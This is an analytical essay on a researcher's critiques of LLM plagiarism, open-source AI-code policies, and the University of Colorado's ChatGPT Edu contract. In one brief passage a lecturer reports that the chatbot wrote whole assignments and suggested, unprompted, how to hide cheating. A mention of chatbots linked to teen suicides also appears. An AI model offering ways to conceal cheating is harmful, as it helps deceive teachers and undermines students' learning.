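Brown has cited *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which tested how much chatbots copy from the web when given ordinary tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial. Up to 15% of their text overlapped with existing web pages, and in the worst cases an entire response did. People who did the same tasks copied far less. Better prompts reduced the average overlap but didn't prevent the worst cases.

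Mossel extends the argument from wording to ideas. An LLM produces text piece by piece and keeps no record linking a passage to its sources. If a researcher asks whether a result is new, the model may reply that it couldn't find the result anywhere, and the researcher then announces a discovery. The original author gets no credit, even though no one has lied. Mossel expects this is already common in published research, but he infers it from how widely scientists use LLMs and hasn't measured it.

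Mossel also concedes the best objection, that LLMs sometimes attribute their sources correctly. Many systems now search the web and link to what they find, though the links don't always support the text. It is also hard to determine whether an LLM has copied a given idea. As Mossel points out, that depends on finding a near-duplicate in the training data, which the developers of the major commercial models don't publish.

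Brown's legal claim is weaker. Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. He argues that LLMs manipulate only expression and so inherently infringe copyright. He also doubts that US law's fair use exception should cover output with no attribution. However, attribution isn't one of the four factors in the fair use statute, and two federal rulings from June 2025, which Mossel summarises, went largely against Brown's position. In the first, the court held that Anthropic's training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic reportedly settled for $1.5 billion. In the second, Meta won on a narrow record, and the court stressed that it wasn't declaring such training legal in general. The law may still change, since Elsevier and other publishers sued Meta in May 2026, but Brown's claim that LLMs inherently infringe goes well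 beyond what these courts found.

### Rules for scientific software

Brown has helped turn some of these concerns into practical rules. pyOpenSci, a community whose volunteers review scientific Python software, began discussing LLM-generated code when Leah Wasser (lwasser on GitHub) reported the first submission that acknowledged using an LLM, in a GitHub post titled *Develop policy around LLM generated code in our packages submissions*. She asked about licences, the ethics of the technology, and whether volunteers should spend time reviewing code that no human had written.

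Brown is the second of seven authors on *Navigating LLMs in Open Source* (2025), the post that explained the resulting policy. Wasser, Brown and colleagues ask developers to disclose any use of generative AI, describe how they used it, and say what checks a person made before submission. Developers remain responsible for all their code.

The post explains that even permissive open-source licences usually require anyone who copies the code to credit its authors. An LLM can reproduce code almost exactly without the credit, and the user has no way to trace the code's source. Wasser and colleagues think this risk is lower for routine work, such as tidying existing code, and higher for algorithms and specialised scientific logic. They suggest using an LLM to study possible approaches to an algorithm or specialised logic and then writing the code oneself, since anyone who understands an algorithm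 well enough to review it can often write it.

The tone is much milder than in Brown's own posts. The group says it doesn't judge people for using LLMs, whereas Brown has called LLMs "the plagiarism machine". Its main practical concern is that the volunteers can't review code in depth as fast as an LLM can write it.

The *Journal of Open Source Software* has similar rules. It allows generative AI but requires authors to name the tools and versions, say where they used them, and confirm that people checked the output and made the main design decisions. Reviewers may use AI for minor tasks such as checking grammar, but must make every judgement themselves.

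In January 2026 the journal also changed its acceptance criteria. Smith explained that it used to require about three months' worth of work, which stopped being a useful test once AI could write code so quickly. Editors now look for evidence that other researchers use the software, that it was carefully designed, and that it was developed in public. Projects developed in private first need at least six months of public history. Brown's name doesn't appear in the policy or in Smith's announcement, so his documented influence is on pyOpenSci's rules, not the journal's.

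rOpenSci, which reviews scientific software in a similar way, points out a drawback of disclosure in *Software Review in the Era of AI* (2026). If authors say AI wrote all their tests, one reviewer may skip the tests while another examines little else. rOpenSci still chose to ask for openness about AI use.

### A course without AI or policing

In his autumn 2025 syllabus, Brown asked students not to use AI for any part of the course, which was stricter than any of these policies. He explained that he sets assignments to find out how each student understands the subject and to correct their mental model, not to fix their code or to get "a hundred mediocre implementations of an algorithm".

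Text or code from an LLM defeats this purpose because it doesn't express the student's understanding. Brown calls it a counterfeit that may trick him into giving feedback on a mental model that doesn't exist. He compares it to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a computer with fake requests until it can't answer real ones. He also argues that students need to struggle with problems to learn, and that those who avoid the struggle on simple questions will be more lost when they face real ones.

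Brown nevertheless refuses to monitor students. Strange questions that LLMs get wrong would confuse beginners and have to become more obscure every year, and he thinks supervised written exams would make the course more about credentials than learning. He prefers mutual trust, which fits the rest of the course. Students set their own goals and track their progress in a portfolio, and he gives them written feedback on their work but no scores. This removes one reason to cheat, though students short of time still have another. The university's honour code still requires him to report misconduct he learns of.

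The argument about mental models is strong, but it supports a narrower rule than the one Brown adopted. It explains why students shouldn't submit an LLM's work as their own, but not why they shouldn't ask an LLM to question them about a proof or explain a confusing page, the kinds of use Replication Index recommends. To object to those, Brown has to rely on his claim that AI removes a struggle students need. Wasser and colleagues quote the researcher Hamsa Bastani, who worries similarly that people who use these tools as a crutch won't build the skills they need to use them well later. But much depends on how students use the tool, because a student who asks an LLM for questions instead of answers still has to struggle to answer them.

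## Opposing the University of Colorado's contract with OpenAI (2026)

On 11 February 2026, the semester after Brown asked his students not to use AI, the University of Colorado (CU), whose four campuses include Boulder, announced a three-year agreement with OpenAI for ChatGPT Edu, the version of ChatGPT sold to universities. It costs $2 million a year for up to 100,000 users, according to Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access* (2026), or $20 a person. CU's central office pays for the first year, after which each campus decides how many licences to fund. The contract is renewable annually.

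CU's president, Todd Saliman, said students and employees needed equal access to the technology. ChatGPT Edu has higher usage limits than the free version and a separate environment for each campus's data, which OpenAI promises not to use to train its models. The University of Colorado's *ChatGPT Edu soon to be available for eligible CU faculty* says the President's AI Working Group, which included experts from every campus, recommended OpenAI after a review.

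### From the announcement to the student delay

Aaron Gluck, a doctoral student in computer science, wrote a letter of dissent with other students and faculty who work on natural language processing. It had over 450 signatures by 7 March (Montgomery 2026, *University of Colorado Boulder signs $2 million deal with OpenAI*, in the student newspaper, the *CU Independent*) and nearly 800 by early April (Castle 2026, *‘Cancel it’: CU students, profs sound the alarm on AI deal*). The signatories argued that CU had followed hype instead of evidence that the product helps people learn. Gluck, who belongs to a federally funded institute that studies AI in education, told Castle that AI has a place in learning if students still have to wrestle with ideas.

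Professors in media studies and computer science held a teach-in on 3 March. Montgomery, who covered it, quotes Brown on the contract but doesn't say he spoke there. Two days later Deb Palmer submitted the *Resolution to Postpone Deployment of ChatGPT Edu* (2026) to the Boulder Faculty Assembly (BFA), which represents faculty and is elected by them. Palmer wanted to delay deployment until after the short May term, citing the contract's privacy and liability clauses and the lack of an ethics policy. On 2 April she amended the resolution, and members tabled it because some worried the amendment had changed the original.

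By then CU had made some concessions. On 19 March it amended the contract's section on student data. The same day, *Message from President Saliman and the Chancellors* (Saliman, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) postponed student access until 14 August. The delay was requested by the Faculty Council, which represents faculty across the CU system, and the message cited concerns about disruption to the learning environment. Faculty and staff still got access on 31 March, after a training course that the BFA's chair, Alastair Norcross, said took about five minutes.

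### Who decides about teaching

Brown presented his case at a special meeting of the Boulder Faculty Assembly (BFA) on 16 April, according to the *BFA Special Assembly Meeting Minutes* (2026). He spoke as co-president of the Boulder chapter of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which campaigns for academic freedom and for shared governance, the principle that faculty take part in a university's major decisions. He had already read the same statement to the Regents, CU's governing board. The statement was linked to a recommendation on AI policy by Brown and by Faith Boninger and Alex Molnar of the National Education Policy Center.

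His first complaint was about who made the decision. He argued that Regent Law 5 puts the faculty in charge of pedagogy and curriculum, yet the BFA's chair learned of the agreement only the night before. In March he had told Montgomery that neither the Faculty Council nor any campus's faculty assembly had consented.

In *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement*, Boulder's provost acknowledged concerns that CU hadn't broadly consulted faculty, staff or students before finalising the contract. She denied that the contract weakens faculty authority, saying that nobody has to use ChatGPT and that teachers still set the rules for their own courses.

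Brown's complaint about the lack of consultation is therefore well supported. It is less clear whether CU broke Regent Law 5, because that depends on whether buying optional software counts as a decision about teaching. Brown can still ask his students not to use AI, but Scott Ritner, a political science lecturer who also bans it, pointed out that a student can now reply that the university provides it. Brown relies on trust and told Montgomery that he has no way to enforce his request, so an official endorsement does more damage to his course than to one with supervised exams.

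Jonathan Lack of the cinema studies department told the meeting that when he tested ChatGPT Edu, it wrote entire assignments without pushback and once suggested, unprompted, how to hide evidence of cheating. He found no more safeguards against dishonesty than in the free version.

### Student data and legal liability

Boninger, who studies schools' contracts with technology companies, told the meeting that the original contract allowed OpenAI to own de-identified student data, which has names and similar details removed, and to use it commercially. In her view, the amendment allowed much the same thing through opaque references to privacy law.

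She and Brown objected that the contract names OpenAI as a "school official". Under FERPA, the federal law on student records, a company with that status can see records without asking the student, provided the school controls how the company handles them. Boninger argued that CU has no real control because it can't inspect OpenAI's internal policies or proprietary systems. She also said that the contract sets no clear limit on how long OpenAI keeps data, and that it lets the company advertise to students and share potentially identifiable data with police. The contract does prohibit selling student data, according to Colorado Public Radio's *CU faculty, staff and students push back against university-controlled AI rollout*.

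Brown himself complained that the amendment makes CU the owner of content that students create, when students own their work. Colorado Public Radio also reported that the contract treats student data as the university's property, though "data" in a contract may not include an essay. Naming the students as owners could stop OpenAI from claiming the material just as well, if that is the clause's only purpose.

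Stevens defended the contract mainly as an improvement on how people were already using ChatGPT. More than 28,000 people at Boulder, including over 3,000 faculty and staff, had registered accounts with their university addresses. She said that conversations in ChatGPT Edu are private by default, that the university's IT staff can't monitor them, and that OpenAI must inform CU of any legal request for its data unless the law forbids it. Ravinder Singh, who chairs the Faculty Council's committee on educational policy, dismissed the argument from existing use as a bandwagon fallacy.

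Singh is right that 28,000 accounts don't show that ChatGPT is good for education, but they are a reason to offer a safer version if people will keep using ChatGPT anyway. However, users get the extra protection only when they switch, and CU didn't block the less secure versions. The Boulder Faculty Assembly's summary of faculty comments, *Synthesis of OpenAI Contract Comments* (2026), calls the security benefits limited for this reason.

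Brown also objected that the contract makes CU liable for content that students generate and requires it to cover OpenAI's losses from certain legal claims. He argued that this creates a conflict of interest if a chatbot coaches a student towards suicide or stalking, because the university ought to support the student but could lose money if OpenAI were found responsible. Castle linked to news reports on three Coloradans, two of them teenagers, who died by suicide after interacting with AI chatbots.

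Both sides seem to accept that the indemnity exists. According to the BFA's summary, faculty heard that the risk was negligible, while the critics thought a lawsuit was unlikely but could be enormously expensive. The strength of Brown's argument depends on which claims the clause covers. CU would have little financial stake in a case about a suicide if the clause covers only disputes over what users upload, such as copyrighted text, but the conflict would be serious if it covers any claim arising from students' use.

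### Bias, reliability and the case for AI in teaching

Brown told the meeting that products like ChatGPT show "the strongest covert racism against speakers of African American English" that experiments have ever observed. His wording closely resembles the main finding of a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. They gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the writers were like. The models associated the African American English with stereotypes more negative than any that researchers had recorded from people. The paper is good evidence for Brown's claim about the models it tested, including GPT-4, but CU bought newer models.

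Joshua Nunziato, who teaches at Boulder's Leeds School of Business, thought the discussion had too little data behind it. Another speaker had mentioned thousands of studies of AI bias, but Nunziato said he could find only two credible ones in which AI amplified racial or gender bias beyond the level already present in people. Comparing AI with people is the right way to decide whether AI makes matters worse. Hofmann's paper makes an imperfect version of this comparison, because it sets the models' reactions to a dialect beside people's stated views of African Americans.

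Brown also said that these products fail tests of construct validity (whether a test measures what its designers intended) and that nobody has adequate protocols for making them reliable. He had made the same argument about validation in his earlier posts. He added that CU was giving teachers a financial incentive to use AI despite studies showing that it harms learning.

Nunziato answered that he encourages students to use AI under detailed guidelines and has seen their work improve. He also uses it to give them better and faster feedback, though not to grade, and thinks it could give every student a personal tutor. But he attributed these benefits to frontier models, the most capable ones available, and said that ChatGPT Edu isn't one, so his speech supports using AI in teaching more than it supports the contract.

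Other AI users had the same reservation. Nate Wasylik, a second-year student, said that enthusiasts resented paying for an inferior model as much as opponents resented paying for any model. Loren Hough, a physicist whose lab often uses AI, had his students ask several models the same question, and ChatGPT gave the worst answer.

The difference in quality also weakens Saliman's argument about equality. Lori Emerson, a professor of media studies, pointed out that some students would still pay $200 a month for a more capable version. The contract does help students who can't pay anything, since free users in March got ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model.

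Jeremiah Contreras, who directs digital innovation in teaching at Leeds, shared the concerns about OpenAI but considered disengagement the bigger risk. He said students already use AI, often with no data protection, so faculty should help shape how they use it. Leeds set up committees and syllabus policies in March 2024, including wording for teachers who want to ban AI. He reported that deliberate use can improve critical thinking and expose gaps in students' understanding. His example is encouraging, but Leeds began this work almost two years before CU signed with OpenAI, so the work doesn't require a university-wide licence.

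### The emissions estimate

Brown also estimated the contract's greenhouse gas emissions, which Montgomery reported as 138,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, a unit that weights each gas by its warming effect. This would add about 50% to the Boulder campus's emissions. That percentage matches the campus's 2019 total of about 260,000 tonnes, of which 130,471 came from fuel and electricity and 129,625 from indirect sources.

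Montgomery says that 100,000 users are 0.03% of the US population and that 138,000 tonnes is 0.03% of total US emissions. But 138,000 tonnes is 0.03% of 460 million tonnes, and the United States emits around 6 billion tonnes a year. The 460 million may be an estimate of emissions from AI alone. At the April meeting, the geographer Emily Yeh cited a prediction that AI companies' data centres would add 9% to US emissions by 2030. Nine per cent of 5.1 billion tonnes, roughly the country's annual CO2 emissions without other gases, is about 460 million. The match could be a coincidence.

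Even on that basis, the estimate has several problems. It gives each CU user an equal share of the country's AI emissions, including those from businesses with no connection to CU. It treats all that use as new, although many people at CU already had accounts. It also compares the AI emissions of users on four campuses with the emissions of one campus.

Kenneth Christensen, the chancellor of CU Denver and a mechanical engineer, offered a much more reassuring comparison. According to Colorado Public Radio, he said studies show that an active daily user making 15 prompts is equivalent to a short car commute. This could mean one drive per day of use or one per year, a 365-fold difference. The table assumes a five-mile drive at 400 grams of CO2 a mile. The last row instead uses 0.34 watt-hours per average query, a figure Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave in 2025.

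| Basis | One user, per year | 100,000 users, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Brown's estimate | 1,380 kg | 138,000 tonnes |
| One short drive per day of use | 730 kg | 73,000 tonnes |
| One short drive per year of use | 2 kg | 200 tonnes |
| 15 average queries a day | About 0.7 kg | About 70 tonnes |

Altman's figure fits the yearly reading far better. It leaves out the energy used to train models, and long tasks use much more than an average query, but these would have to multiply the total by about 2,000 to reach Brown's number, so his estimate is probably far too high for ordinary chatbot use. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its emissions, which Yeh said it doesn't do.

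CU advises people to limit the environmental impact by optimising their prompts and turning off AI features they don't need. Brown called this "classic greenwashing". If the low figures are right, he has a point, because the advice would save almost nothing.

### The surveys and the renewal decision

The Boulder Faculty Assembly surveyed faculty from 16 to 30 April and received 207 responses. According to its *Responses to Open AI survey* (2026), about 67% thought the agreement amounted to an endorsement of AI that conflicted with their right to choose the learning tools for their courses. About 47% said the partnership was not in the university's interests. Of the faculty who replied to an earlier request for comments, 82% had major issues with the contract.

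Respondents chose to take part, and the survey opened on the day of a meeting where most speakers opposed the contract. The results show that many faculty object, but not what share of all faculty do. Supporters may also have kept quiet. One faculty member who favours teaching students to use AI responsibly asked someone else to read out a statement because they feared social and professional consequences.

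Saliman defended the contract to the BFA on 23 April, again citing the number of existing accounts and saying that faculty could decide whether to use ChatGPT. Members then voted 46 to 1, with two abstentions, for a motion on AI guidelines, according to the Boulder Faculty Assembly's *BFA General Assembly Meeting Minutes* (2026). They asked the provost to maintain ethical guidelines and to include faculty representatives in groups that oversee AI. They also opposed using AI to replace employees or to decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. The motion was considerably milder than the cancellation that Emerson and Gluck wanted.

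The BFA's summary of the survey comments went further and recommended not renewing the contract. It suggested spending the money on training faculty, on frontier models for courses whose teachers request them, and on looking for alternatives. Jeremy Koch, a mechanical engineer, had told the April meeting that $2 million could instead buy a thousand laptops for low-income students or pay about 20 support staff.

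Students at CU's Colorado Springs campus got access on 14 August, according to AI commentator Goryachev. CU Boulder's news page reported that the BFA discussed a resolution on the contract in October. The renewal deadline is the end of 2026, and the BFA planned to survey faculty again in November to inform the decision.
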